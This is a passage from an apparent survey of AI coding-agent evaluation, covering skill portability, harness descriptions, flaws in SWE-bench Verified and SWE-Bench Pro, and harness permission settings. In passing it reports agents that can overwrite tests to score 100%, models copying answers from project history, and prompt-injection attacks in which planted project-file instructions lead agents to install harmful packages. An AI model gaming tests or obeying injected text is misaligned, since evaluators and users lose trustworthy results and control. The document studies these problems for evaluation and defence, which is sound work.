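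The library's documentation lists six supported hosts, including Claude Code, Codex and Cursor, but Kassis and colleagues describe portability between hosts as "intended, not tested". Hosts install skills in different places, name their tools differently, wrap different text around the descriptions and permit different actions. Two hosts can therefore read the same file correctly and still behave differently. Testing every skill in all six hosts would mean covering 978 combinations, before any repeated runs.

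Skills also take up context. The 163 descriptions alone occupy 14,246 tokens, or 7.1% of a 200,000-token window. The library includes 46 example workflows that each use several skills. The median workflow needs 47,706 tokens for descriptions and instructions, which fits in a 200,000-token window but not in a 32,000-token one. If the model also opened every reference document, 29 of the 46 workflows would overflow even the 200,000-token window, so whether a skill works can depend on how much the model reads.

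Thareja, Rynge and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Frontier-Model Agent Skills with Open-Weight Models in a Science Gateway*, tested the effect of changing the model while keeping the host the same. Their website helps scientists write workflows for Pegasus, a system that runs large analyses across many computers. The team had developed the agent skills with Claude but wanted to offer the service for free, which required open-weight models. They ran 21 such models on 17 tasks, including 12 that asked for a complete workflow or part of one. A judging model scored the results from 0 to 1.

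With one attempt per task at building workflows, the open-weight models scored between 0.221 and 0.707, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.786. In repeated runs of the same tasks with Claude and three of the open-weight models, Claude averaged 0.820 and the best of the three, deepseek-v4-flash, averaged 0.761. The skills were clearly usable outside the model family that produced them. It is less clear how much they helped, because each score combines the model's own ability with the benefit of the skill. Separating the two would require running every model with and without the skills.

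The failures often came from instructions that Claude had understood but other models read differently. One skill gave a project's destination as an absolute path, but the host's file tool expected a path relative to the working folder. Qwen3.5-122b put its project in the wrong place in all four attempts. After the team changed the path to a relative one, the model succeeded in three of four. The team also defined an unexplained placeholder and listed the files that the agent had to deliver, which some models had left out when they declared the work finished.

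Thareja and colleagues report that the same correction helped one model substantially, another partly, and a third not at all. They tried the corrections only on individual models during early runs, so this is a warning to test each one on several models, not an estimate of how often corrections fail to carry over. The value of examples also differed between models. A companion study had found that examples helped a frontier model, but when Thareja's team hid them from four of the better open-weight models, the average score on automatic checks changed by only 0.009, well within the range of chance.

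A skill can also appear to fail with a new model because of a fault in the test infrastructure. The team recorded 82 such defects that could have changed a score, and 41 of them first looked like failures of the model. In one case, the evaluation software did not recognise a question from Claude and ended the attempt. After the team fixed this and reran the task, Claude's score on the automatic checks rose from 0.179 to 0.971.

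### Moving software to another operating system

A skill that tells the agent to run a ".sh" file will usually work on Linux and macOS, but Windows needs extra software to run it. *SkillBridge* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) looked for such defects in 1,090 public skills on Linux, macOS and Windows. It treats each skill as a contract with five parts: the written guide, the files and scripts, the stated list of supported systems, the software the skill needs, and its assumptions about the operating system. A failed task counts as a compatibility defect only if one of those assumptions explains it, since a missing password or a poor plan can cause the same failure.

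The method, also called SkillBridge, has three stages. First, a program searches each skill for warning signs, such as a command that exists on only one system, and ignores any that the skill already provides an alternative for. Next, an agent attempts tasks with the flagged skills on the target system, and a reviewing agent decides what caused any failure. Finally, agents repair the part of the contract at fault and rerun the tasks.

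Xu and colleagues confirmed 175 cases that they could test before and after repair. Of these, 108 were on Windows (9.9% of the skills), 42 on Linux (3.9%) and 25 on macOS (2.3%). The true rates are probably higher, because the search missed about a third of the confirmed defects where the team could check it. Some cases had more than one cause, so the table lists 205 causes.

| Cause | Linux | macOS | Windows | Example |
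|---|---|---|---|---|
| commands, paths and shells | 11 | 18 | 57 | a script that only a Unix shell can run |
| applications built for one system | 31 | 11 | 23 | AppleScript, which exists only on Apple computers |
| installation of required software | 16 | 6 | 9 | instructions for only one system's package manager |
| false claims of support | 0 | 0 | 16 | a skill that lists Windows but has no Windows files |
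| permissions and desktop sessions | 3 | 3 | 1 | a script that needs a screen on a server without one |

One of the repaired skills recalculates spreadsheets with LibreOffice. Its script originally used the same program name and Unix settings on every system. The repaired script uses the Windows program name on Windows and applies the Unix settings only on systems that use them. On Windows, the skill passed five of nine tasks before the repair and all nine afterward.

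Most repairs did not improve results. Of the 175 cases, 44 improved, 111 stayed the same and 20 got worse. The overall share of tasks passed rose from 30.6% to 38.4%. Part of this gain may be chance, because the study selected skills that had failed, and some of those would do better on a second attempt without any repair. Most tasks still failed after the repairs, so removing a known incompatibility was often not enough. Xu and colleagues also did not consistently retest repaired skills on the systems where those skills had already worked, so a repair for Windows could have broken something on Linux.

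The staged process added little to the repairs. A single agent that received the same defect reports but no reviewer feedback reached 37.4%, although it made results worse in 31 cases, compared with 20 for the staged process. The search for warning signs helped more, by reducing the number of test runs. Among 1,298 Linux and macOS candidates, it led to 38 defects in 185 test runs, while choosing candidates at random would have taken about 865. Yet Xu and colleagues estimate that testing all 1,298 would have cost only about $78 in model fees, taken 171 hours of agent time, and found all 57 known defects. Skill library maintainers who can afford the machines and the reviewing may prefer to test everything.

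### Shared formats and tool protocols

Any host that follows the SKILL.md format can load a skill by finding its name, description and instructions, but the format doesn't guarantee that they are accurate. The 16 false claims of Windows support appeared in the metadata or guides of skills whose files did not support Windows. A library could catch many such errors by running each skill on every system listed as supported before publishing it.

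The Model Context Protocol (MCP) does a similar job for tools. It gives harnesses a common way to connect to databases, email and other services, so developers do not have to write a separate connection for each harness. But the harness still controls how those tools are presented to the model, as OpenClaw's command line illustrates. Gertler and colleagues add that a harness's support for MCP does not show which tools were available in a particular run, so they recommend keeping the actual list, with the version of each tool's description.

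### Describing every harness by eight components

In October 2026, Gertler and colleagues proposed a standard description that would let people compare harnesses before moving anything between them. It records the harness's version and the model it ran, followed by eight components. The table gives their example, which describes Claude Code 2.0, released in September 2025, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the main model. They compiled it from public documentation.

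| Component | What it covers | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestration and planning | how the agent divides the task, orders the steps and stops | a main agent that plans, acts and revises, and can delegate to subagents |
| Context and memory | what the model sees and what the harness keeps | conversation history, instruction and memory files, automatic summaries near the context limit |
| Tool and action interfaces | which actions are available | shell commands, reading and editing files, MCP tools |
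| Operational knowledge | standing instructions and procedures | CLAUDE.md files, rules and skills |
| Sandboxing | technical limits on files, networks and programs | bubblewrap on Linux and Seatbelt on macOS, for sandboxed shell commands |
| Permission model | what is automatic, needs approval or is forbidden | several modes, with allow, deny and ask rules for each tool |
| Verification, evaluation and observability | how the harness checks and records the work | automated tests, code-style checks, review of changes |
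| Execution runtime and lifecycle management | retries, time limits and resuming | sessions that can resume; shell commands stop after 120 seconds by default and 600 at most |

Such a description would have helped in the invented case of laboratory C, whose harness blocked the holiday skill's download, because comparing the two laboratories' sandboxing entries would have revealed the difference. The Claude Code entry also shows that this harness uses different sandboxing software on Linux and macOS, so even a single harness can vary between computers. A rival template, HarnessCard, combines sandboxing and permissions in one field, which would make both differences harder to see.

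Some agents can edit their own instructions or tools, so their configurations can change while they work. The proposal is therefore to record the configuration at the start and end of each run, along with every important change. Claude Code does not produce these records, but they can be partly reconstructed from its logs. Some companies may also refuse to publish descriptions that reveal design choices they consider trade secrets.

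The main limitation is that a description can list the differences between two harnesses but cannot show which of them matter. Nano-agent and R2E-Gym probably differ in several of the eight components, and finding the cause of Devstral-2's gap would still require changing them one at a time. Gertler and colleagues derived the components mainly from coding agents and regard their use for other kinds of work as a hypothesis. They also say the scheme should change if independent researchers cannot apply it consistently. Testing this would require several teams to describe the same harness and compare their answers.

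### The case for tuning a harness to its model

Poor portability is not always a defect. A company that sells one model in one harness has good reason to design them for each other. Gertler and colleagues cite a benchmark on reproducing scientific papers in which GPT-4o solved 21.5% of the hard tasks in a harness designed for that work and 6.7% in a general-purpose one. Users of the specialised system benefit from the better performance even if its parts would work badly elsewhere.

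Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI4AI at Test-Time*, provide stronger evidence that tuning can help. They had strong models write harnesses for a weaker one, GPT-5.4-mini, using 5% of the questions from four benchmarks about what people in short stories believe and want. The best harness raised the weaker model's average accuracy from 0.49 to 0.91 without further training. The benchmarks used single questions rather than long tasks with tools, so the gain for a typical agent could be quite different.

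The successful harnesses were tuned to the benchmarks as well as to the model. They moved unreliable reasoning into ordinary code, enforced the answer format and sent questions from each benchmark to a procedure written for that benchmark. On one of the four benchmarks, the models writing the harnesses found rules that could determine the answers, so much of the score there came from the harness and is little evidence of GPT-5.4-mini's ability.

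Close tuning also causes problems when a model disappears. During the study by Thareja and colleagues, two of the 21 open-weight models vanished from their servers and a third stopped responding. The website's developers wanted a system they could move, so they chose a Qwen model as the default because several providers offered one, even though deepseek-v4-flash had scored 0.183 higher at building workflows.

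A company that does not plan to move its agent to another platform can still test whether a tuned harness will help with its own work by running the same model in that harness and in a plain one, on tasks the harness's developers have never seen. If the tuned harness keeps its advantage, the tuning suits the model and the type of work, but if the advantage disappears, the developers had fitted the harness to the benchmark's questions.

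## Do agent benchmarks measure what they claim to measure?

Tuning a harness to a benchmark's questions can raise a score without making the agent better at the work, and so can a mistake in the benchmark. If the hidden tests for the working-days task never include a period that ends on a public holiday, an agent could pass without fixing the bug. A correct repair could also fail if the tests call a new function by a name that only the maintainers knew. Laboratory B could reproduce both results exactly, even though neither would show whether the agent had fixed the bug.

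*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) names two conditions under which a benchmark measures what it claims to measure. *Task validity* means that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. *Outcome validity* means that the grader passes an agent if and only if it solved the task. Task validity fails when a shortcut lets an agent succeed without the ability, or when a fault in the environment makes the task impossible for an agent that has it. Outcome validity fails when the grader accepts bad work or rejects good work.

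### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

Zhu and colleagues turned these conditions into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. They began with 78 benchmarks, nearly all of which large AI developers had cited when releasing models between January 2024 and March 2025, and selected 17 that test agents. The checklist draws on good practice in those benchmarks, errors other researchers had documented, the software testing literature, and the team's experience building benchmarks.

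Ten items concern task validity, such as whether the agent can access the answers, whether files from an earlier task remain in the environment, and whether an automatic solver can complete every task. The items on outcome validity depend on the type of grader. For example, a grader that searches a reply for a phrase must handle negation, and a benchmark that grades with unit tests needs evidence that the tests are good. Another 13 items cover reporting, including whether the builders publish the score of a trivial agent.

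The team then assessed ten benchmarks, giving one point for each item a benchmark satisfied. Seven lost points for task validity, seven for outcome validity and all ten for reporting. The table shows the six with the clearest measured errors. Its percentages come from the project's website, *Establishing Best Practices for Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*. The other four benchmarks were MLE-bench, Cybench, GAIA and BIRD.

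| Benchmark | Task validity | Outcome validity | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench | 100 | 50 | an agent that does nothing passes 38% of airline tasks |
| SWE-bench Verified | 100 | 50 | incorrect repairs passed the tests on 5.2% of tasks |
| OSWorld | 80 | 66.7 | changes to live websites broke 13 of 46 browser tasks |
| SWE-Lancer | 80 | 50 | an agent can overwrite the tests and score 100% |
| KernelBench | 80 | 0 | weak tests inflate the share of correct programs by about 31 points |
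| WebArena | 40 | 50 | lenient grading inflates scores by 1.4 to 5.2 points |

In some τ-bench tasks, the simulated customer wants something that the airline's rules forbid, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The agent should refuse, so the grader checks that the booking database is unchanged. An agent that returns an empty reply also leaves the database unchanged, so the grader wrongly passes it. An agent that returned an empty reply on every task scored 38%, ahead of the 35% scored by an agent using GPT-4o.

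Zhu and colleagues call this a 38% overestimate, but that figure applies only to an agent that does nothing. An agent that looks up the rules and refuses passes legitimately, so subtracting 38 points from its score would be wrong. The flaw mainly makes low scores uninterpretable. Running a do-nothing agent requires almost no resources and would have exposed the flaw, but the τ-bench paper did not report results for one.

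The team also used the checklist to repair CVE-Bench, a benchmark of attacks on vulnerable websites that Zhu and some of the same colleagues had built. In one kind of attack, the agent tests a guess by sending a query that makes the database pause if the guess is correct. The original grader checked the database's log for the command SLEEP, so an agent could pass by putting the word anywhere in a query, even if the database never paused. This inflated performance by 32.5 percentage points. In another kind of attack, the agent had to trick the website into contacting a forbidden server, but it could pass by contacting the server itself. Fixing this flaw lowered success rates by 10 points. The paper's headline claim, that the checklist cut overestimation by 33%, evidently refers to the first repair and means percentage points.

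The checklist's scores are only a rough guide. SWE-Lancer gets 80 for task validity even though an agent can score 100% without doing any work, because the checklist deducts no more for a fatal flaw than for a minor one. SWE-bench Verified gets 100, partly because every task comes with a repair that the project's maintainers accepted, which Zhu and colleagues took as proof that an agent could solve it. But that repair passes the maintainers' own tests almost by definition, so it does not show that someone who has read only the bug report could write code that passes them.

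### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to remove flawed tasks from SWE-bench. Working with the original SWE-bench team, it had software developers check the tests and issue descriptions. Three developers reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and the 500 that passed became the new benchmark.

An early outside check of SWE-bench Verified was fairly reassuring. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, Brand and Denain (June 2025) examined the five best systems on the leaderboard and found 85 tasks that none of them had solved. They read 40 of these and judged 14 (35%) invalid. Applying that rate to all 85 implied that about 6% of the benchmark was faulty. Extending it to tasks that only one or two systems had solved raised the figure to 10%. They concluded that the true rate was between 5% and 10%.

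OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (23 February 2026) reports a much worse estimate. OpenAI selected 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team rechecked any flaw they reported. The reviewers found material flaws in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). In 49 tasks, what OpenAI calls "narrow" tests required code details that the description did not specify. In 26, "wide" tests checked for features that the description did not mention. The remaining seven had other problems.

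The narrow tests in pylint-4551 reject correct repairs because of a function's name. Pylint checks Python code and includes a program that draws diagrams of a project's classes. A user reported that the diagrams ignored type hints, the notes that state what kind of value a variable holds. The maintainers fixed this by adding a function called `get_annotation`. Their test file begins by importing that function, so a repair that doesn't define a function with that name fails the tests even if its diagrams are correct.

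An agent that reads only the report has no reason to choose the name `get_annotation`. It might add the same behaviour to an existing function and produce the diagrams the user wanted. When the grader loads the test file, Python cannot find `get_annotation` and stops with an import error. The grader marks the repair as failed, and no test in the file checks a diagram.

The wide tests in sympy-18199 require work that the task description doesn't mention. In SymPy, a mathematics library, `nthroot_mod(a, n, p)` finds the numbers x for which xⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by p. According to the task description, the function misses the answer x = 0 when a is a multiple of p. For example, `nthroot_mod(17*17, 5, 17)` should include x = 0, because 0⁵ and 17 × 17 both leave no remainder when divided by 17. An agent can correct this with a short check for whether p divides a.

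But the maintainers' change fixed three separate reports and also made the function work when p is not prime, which is a harder problem. To solve x² ≡ 1 (mod 15), for instance, a program can find the solutions modulo 3 and modulo 5 and combine them, which gives 1, 4, 11 and 14. The benchmark's description includes only one of the three reports, but its tests cover all three. In OpenAI's runs, models often made the requested repair correctly but failed the tests for the other two reports.

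The 59.4% figure applies only to the 138 hard tasks that OpenAI audited. The 82 flawed tasks among them make up 16.4% of the full 500. OpenAI did not audit the other 362 tasks, which o3 solved consistently. Their tests are unlikely to reject most good repairs, but some may accept bad ones, so 16.4% is best read as a minimum.

Differences in what reviewers counted as a flaw explain most of the gap between this figure and Brand and Denain's. If their 35% rate held for OpenAI's 138 tasks, 48 tasks would be flawed, or 9.7% of the benchmark, which is close to their upper estimate. Brand and Denain also tried to be strict, so they do not seem to have been deliberately lenient. More reviewers per task may simply find more faults. Ganhotra (2026) points out in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that OpenAI published only a few examples and not its verdict on each task. Other researchers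 therefore cannot settle the matter by comparing the two lists.

### Evidence of contamination

OpenAI's second reason for abandoning the benchmark was *contamination*, the presence of benchmark tasks or answers in a model's training data. The tasks come from twelve popular open-source projects whose code, bug reports and release notes have been online for years. Brand and Denain found that half of the bug reports dated from 2020 or earlier and nearly half of all tasks came from one project, Django.

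OpenAI tested for contamination by having GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task. GPT-5 had each task's description, tests and accepted repair, and could try different approaches over 15 turns. One judging model rated how much specific information the questioned model revealed, and another checked that GPT-5 had not given the answer away. All three questioned models reproduced the original repair or exact details of the description for at least some tasks.

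The published examples are not equally strong evidence that models memorised the solutions. Given only a task's identifier, Gemini recalled the bug report and the exact change to a Django rule for valid usernames, which is hard to explain unless it had seen the fix. Claude quoted several lines of code and a comment word for word from Astropy, an astronomy library. But the fix deleted those lines, so they were already in the public code, and Claude had been told in the question what the fix was meant to prevent. Claude had clearly memorised part of Astropy, but this example alone does not show that it had memorised the solution.

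A model can also benefit from knowing about a project's later releases, without recalling any benchmark task. In one Django task, the tests require a new parameter, `edit_only`, which the description does not explicitly request. GPT-5.2 noted in its reasoning that such a parameter might have arrived in Django 4.1 or 4.2, and added it. A developer who had read Django's later release notes could have done the same. Such knowledge is useful at work, but it helps much less with a private company's code, which has no future release notes to learn from.

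None of this shows how many points contamination adds to a score. OpenAI says models exposed to the problems are more likely to succeed, but it gives no figure. Ganhotra cites an older study of short programming exercises by Riddell, Ni and Cohan, who found performance gaps of 32% to 62.5% between the exercises most and least similar to training data. Exercises that resemble a lot of public code may also be easier, so memorization may not explain the whole gap.

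Some benchmark builders consider the danger of contamination overstated for large tasks. Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted* has agents rebuild whole programs that they can run but whose code they cannot read. The original code is public, but Vetto argues that a model trained on it cannot necessarily reconstruct it from the program's behaviour. This is plausible for a large codebase but much less convincing for SWE-bench Verified, where the average repair in the easiest category changes five lines.

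### Scores above the ceiling

If no agent could pass the 82 flawed tasks and every other task were solvable, the highest possible score would be 418 out of 500, or 83.6%. The best published score at the time of the audit was 80.9%, up only six points in six months. Flaws in the benchmark, rather than limits in the models, could therefore have caused the slowdown.

A system that scored 90% would have solved 450 tasks, including at least 32 of the flawed ones. The system might have remembered the repairs, or guessed the missing details from a project's conventions, as OpenAI accepts that some models could do with `get_annotation`. The evaluators might also have corrected the tests or left out some tasks, or the reviewers might have called too many tasks flawed. Researchers would need to see which flawed tasks the system passed, and whether its code contained names or features that appear nowhere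 in the task, to tell these explanations apart.

Systems can score above 83.6%, and even scores below it may partly reflect memorization. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, before any published score had reached 83.6%. Two systems could both score 80%, one by repairing the code as described and the other partly by reproducing memorized fixes from the maintainers.

### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

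In the same February post, OpenAI recommended that developers report scores on SWE-Bench Pro instead. The data company Scale AI built Pro from longer, more realistic tasks, 731 of which are public. When OpenAI questioned models about Pro's tasks, it found fewer and milder signs of contamination, and no model reproduced a complete repair. The post did not mention a comparable review of Pro's tests.

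The LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* raised that problem the next day. It audited 100 randomly chosen tasks with Claude's help and found many tests that barely checked the requested feature. One task required letting users register with an invitation and no email address, but both tests supplied an email address. Another task's tests required a wrong answer. In the software, Flipt, an operator meant to check that a value is not in a list did the opposite because of a bug. The number 3 is not in the list 5, 3.14159, 4, so the operator should return "true", but the maintainers had mistakenly written "false" into their tests. They corrected this later, but the benchmark kept the earlier version, so an agent that implemented the operator correctly would fail.

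OpenAI reached a similar conclusion in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published on 8 July 2026 according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. An automated filter examined the instructions, tests and earlier attempts for all 731 tasks and flagged 286, which OpenAI then had reviewed in two ways. In the first review, AI agents inspected the code and ran tests, and a researcher made the final decision. This identified 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the second, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and identified 249 as broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation four and a half months after making it.

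The flaws included the narrow and wide tests found in the first audit, misleading task descriptions, and tests too weak to catch incomplete work. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task whose instructions specified one space while the hidden test required two. Weak tests raise scores and the other flaws lower them, so a broken benchmark can rank systems wrongly even if the errors cancel out in the average.

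Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so the 30% estimate has a source of uncertainty that an estimate from a random sample would not. It probably undercounts weak tests, which are hard to notice because agents pass them. The engineers named weak tests as the main problem in about 69 tasks, while the AI-assisted review did so in about 30.

The best score on Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, which is higher than the audit's findings should allow. Excluding tasks with weak tests, the AI-assisted count found about 170 tasks whose tests or instructions should block a good solution. An agent that failed all of them could score at most 77%. The system that scored 80.3% must have passed at least 26 of them, or at least 36 by the engineers' count. Memory and lucky guesses could explain these passes too, and Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks models,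 had found some models copying the answer from a project's saved history. Some of the tasks may also be difficult rather than broken.

By July, other organisations had built on SWE-Bench Pro. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety checked its setup by first reproducing the score OpenAI had reported for GPT-5.4. This was good practice, and it confirmed that both organisations ran the test in the same way. It could not reveal that nearly a third of the tasks were faulty, because both used the same tasks and graders.

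### How benchmark authors have responded

OpenAI helped create SWE-bench Verified, so its February post criticized its own benchmark. Zhu and colleagues likewise corrected their own CVE-Bench. Scale AI does not appear to have responded publicly to the July audit. One commenter on the LessWrong post had audited all of SWE-bench Pro, judged 15% to 24% of its tasks unsolvable, and reported this in the benchmark's repository, but received no reply.

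Some researchers have objected that bug reports in SWE-bench often suggest a solution, which makes the tasks too easy. Brand and Denain disagree, because real bug reports often include suggested fixes and many projects request them. Their reply holds if the benchmark is meant to test whether agents can handle ordinary bug reports, but not if it is meant to test whether they can diagnose a bug unaided.

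Brand and Denain also warn against inferring too much from a valid pass. Reviewers estimated that about 90% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified would take an experienced engineer less than an hour, and 87% of the tasks are bug fixes. Even with perfect tests and no contamination, a high score would show that an agent can make small repairs to well-known Python projects, not that it can design a new system.

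### Private and fresh tasks

Keeping tasks private is the most direct protection against contamination. For *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026), Specific Labs licensed code from real businesses and tested eight combinations of model and harness. The best, Fable 5.1 in Claude Code, succeeded in 38.8% of its attempts. But the benchmark has only ten tasks, which each combination attempted eight times, and a different ten tasks could easily change the score by 10 or 15 points.

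Keeping tasks private also prevents other researchers from checking them. If Real-SWE contained a test like the one in pylint-4551, nobody outside the company could find it. The same is true of the benchmarks that AI developers run internally. Ganhotra notes that OpenAI reported 73.1% for GPT-5.5 on a benchmark called Expert-SWE without describing its tasks or how they were vetted.

Private tasks are no longer entirely private once evaluators send them to a model on another company's server. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that some evaluators withheld their proprietary prompts from Claude Fable 5 because of Anthropic's data-retention policy, so they could not fully evaluate the model. A trusted outside auditor could inspect private tasks without publishing them, but readers would have to rely on the auditor's word.

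Benchmarks can also avoid contamination by using fresh tasks. LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of programming problems, records when each problem appeared, so evaluators can choose problems newer than a model's training data. Other researchers can inspect and rerun these tasks, but once developers train new models on data that includes them, evaluators need newer tasks to test those models. Scores from March and September then come from different tasks, and a fair comparison requires rerunning the March system on the September tasks, which is possible only if its developer still offers the model.

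Newer tasks can also be easier or harder than old ones, which complicates measuring contamination by comparing the two. Brand and Denain mention a version of SWE-bench with images in which a model did better on tasks from after its training cutoff, the opposite of what contamination would produce. The sample was small, and the later tasks may have been easier. Using newer tasks also doesn't improve outcome validity, because a builder who automatically collects recent code changes will also collect their narrow and wide tests.

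Replacing a benchmark can change rankings even if no agent has changed. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced Pro in its index of coding agents with DeepSWE, a Datacurve benchmark distinct from the DeepSWE-preview model. According to The Decoder, Codex with GPT-5.5 rose from 65 to 76 points and overtook Claude Code with Opus 4.8, which had 73. Codex had scored only 31 on Pro, compared with 64 to 84 on the other tests. The new ranking may well be more accurate, but readers who compare the May and July indexes will see an improvement that came from changing the test.

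### Expert-written tasks and AI-assisted audits

After its second audit, OpenAI recommended no replacement and called for experienced developers to write benchmarks specifically for testing models. An expert who writes the description and the tests together can make sure they match. In Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), open-source maintainers wrote criteria for whether they would accept a change into a real project. Solutions that fail an essential criterion receive no credit, and the rest receive a weighted score.

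Such criteria cover qualities that unit tests miss, but they involve more judgement, and another team of maintainers might weigh them differently. They also take a lot of work to write and are easy to make stricter. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 54.6% on version 1.1 and 45.5% on version 2.0, while SWE-2 fell from 50.0% to 23.9% and dropped behind Grok 4.7, which it had led. The scores fell because the new tasks are larger and the standards higher, so a score is hard to interpret without its version number. Cognition sells a coding agent, Devin, so it has a commercial interest in what its benchmark rewards.

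Expert review does not guarantee sound tasks. Three experts had approved every task in SWE-bench Verified, including the 82 that later reviewers rejected. One reason may be that a reviewer who reads the accepted repair alongside the tests can easily overlook how much the tests depend on it. Automatic checks can miss this dependence too. The original ProgramBench kept a test only if the real program passed it and a dummy program failed it. That rule would catch a grader that rewards doing nothing, as in τ-bench, but it would miss the flaw in pylint-4551, where the maintainers' repair passes and the unrepaired code fails. Finding that flaw takes a second correct solution by someone who has not seen the first.

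AI agents can now supply many such solutions cheaply and investigate why they fail. OpenAI says this made flaws easier to find than they would have been even a short time earlier. Its agents still missed problems that engineers saw, and the agents' and engineers' reviews overlapped on the type of flaw in only 74% of cases. It would be sensible for agents to search every task and for people to judge the doubtful ones, along with a random sample of the tasks the agents approved. OpenAI's audit of Pro did not include a human check of such a sample.

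Snorkel AI, a data company, goes further in its *Senior SWE-Bench* by using an agent as part of the grader. The agent follows instructions from experts to write tests that fit each submitted solution, so it could examine the diagrams in the pylint task whatever the new function was called. This also lets the builders write short, natural requests, whereas one Pro task needs about 6,000 characters of instructions to specify everything its fixed tests require. But the grader now varies, so two identical solutions might face different tests, and a later version of the grading model might reverse an earlier verdict. Evaluators would have to save the tests written for each solution and grade some solutions several times to measure how often the verdict changes.

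An audit that changes the task list creates a new benchmark, so old scores need recalculating. If the auditors publish their verdict on every task, evaluators can do this by regrading saved code, without rerunning the agents. Ganhotra proposes that leaderboards publish audit results with every score, plus a second score on any cleaner subset of tasks. For SWE-bench Verified, that would mean one score on all 500 tasks and another on the 418 that OpenAI's reviewers did not find flawed. Only OpenAI can currently calculate the second score, because only OpenAI has the full list of tasks its reviewers found flawed.

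## How do permissions and trust assumptions affect a result?

Even when a benchmark's tasks and tests are sound, an agent can solve a task only in ways its harness allows. If a repair needs a missing package and the harness blocks the installation, the score falls even though the model chose the right step. Permissions also affect safety scores, because an agent with no internet access cannot send private data to a stranger even if its model tries to.

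### The choices a harness makes

The designers of a harness decide what an agent may reach, which actions need approval and who gives that approval. They also decide how the harness presents outside text, such as a web page fetched by a tool. If the model can treat that text as an instruction, anyone who can edit the page may be able to direct the agent, an attack known as *prompt injection*. Finally, the designers choose what carries over between sessions, such as notes in a memory file, new skills and approvals the user has already given.

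Joshi lists six kinds of input that a harness should treat as untrusted until its permission rules allow otherwise: the model's own replies, tool and web content, project files, extensions, messages from other agents, and anything that starts the agent when nobody is watching. This advice is hard to follow. When Joshi checked a self-built harness against nine rules about permissions, three held, four failed and two remained untested. One of the failed rules was that outside text should reach the model clearly marked as data.

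*HarnessSecurity-Bench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) checked 40 coding harnesses for ten security mechanisms. It confirmed that the mechanism was present in 205 of the 400 combinations and absent in 83, but could not settle the other 112 from public documents and code. The unresolved share was 53% for closed-source products and 16% for open-source ones. Of the 205 confirmed mechanisms, 109 stay off until the user turns them on, so a paper that names its harness but not its settings leaves readers unsure which protections were active.

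### Default settings in Claude Code and Codex

The table compares the documented settings of Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, as of late 2026.

| Choice | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Files | Manual mode requires approval for most edits; auto mode trusts the working folder | a sandbox usually confines changes to the current workspace, but the agent can read more widely |
| Network | Manual mode requires approval for most access; in auto mode, a second model reviews it | off |
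| Who approves | the second model in auto mode, the user in Manual mode | the user, or a reviewer agent if the user selects one |
| Nobody available | the harness denies any action that needs approval | under the "never" policy, the agent cannot ask to go beyond its sandbox |

OpenAI separates what Codex can technically do from when it must ask for approval. The operating system enforces the sandbox, and the agent requests approval to act outside it. Replacing the user with a reviewer agent does not widen the sandbox, so OpenAI's *Auto-review* calls it "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". Claude Code depends more on reviewing individual actions, although users can add a sandbox for shell commands.

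These defaults also change between versions. According to Anthropic's documentation, interactive sessions start in auto mode from version 2.1.283; before that, only some subscription plans had this default. Unattended runs start in Manual mode from version 2.1.302. Earlier versions could start them in auto mode if the program did not download certain settings from Anthropic, for example because the user had turned off usage reporting. Two laboratories using the same model and the same older version of Claude Code could therefore have run it under different permissions because only one of them had turned off usage reporting.

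Results also depend on who or what approves an agent's requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of requests. In an experiment, the company paid 1,053 testers to do coding work and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, while the second model blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers also became less careful during a session, with their rejection rate falling from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

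The testers' own files were not at risk, so they may have been less careful than people at work. The experiment covered only dangerous commands, so it does not show how often the second model blocks harmless ones. Anthropic was also defending a change to its own product. Even so, the gap is large enough to show that "approval required" can describe very different levels of protection.

A test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs shows the combined effect of a sandbox and a reviewer agent. GPT-5.6 Sol ran in Codex against 72 prompt-injection scenarios, ten times each. The attacks succeeded 19.0% of the time with full access and 5.8% of the time with the reviewer agent. OpenAI defines full access as having neither a sandbox nor approval requests, so the test does not show whether the sandbox or the reviewer mattered more.

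### One model under two permission settings

Suppose two systems use the same model and harness but differ in one setting. The open system may install any software. The gated system must request approval for each installation, and the harness denies every request because nobody is there to answer. Both attempt 100 repair tasks, 40 of which require a missing package. They also take a safety test of 50 tasks in which a project file contains an instruction to install a harmful package that the user never asked for.

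The last column of the table shows the gated system with a person who approves every legitimate request and catches dangerous ones as often as Anthropic's testers did.

| Measure | Open | Gated, nobody answers | Gated, a person answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair tasks solved, of 100 | 80 | 52 | 80 |
| Harmful installations attempted, of 50 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Harmful installations completed, of 50 | 20 | 0 | about 17 |

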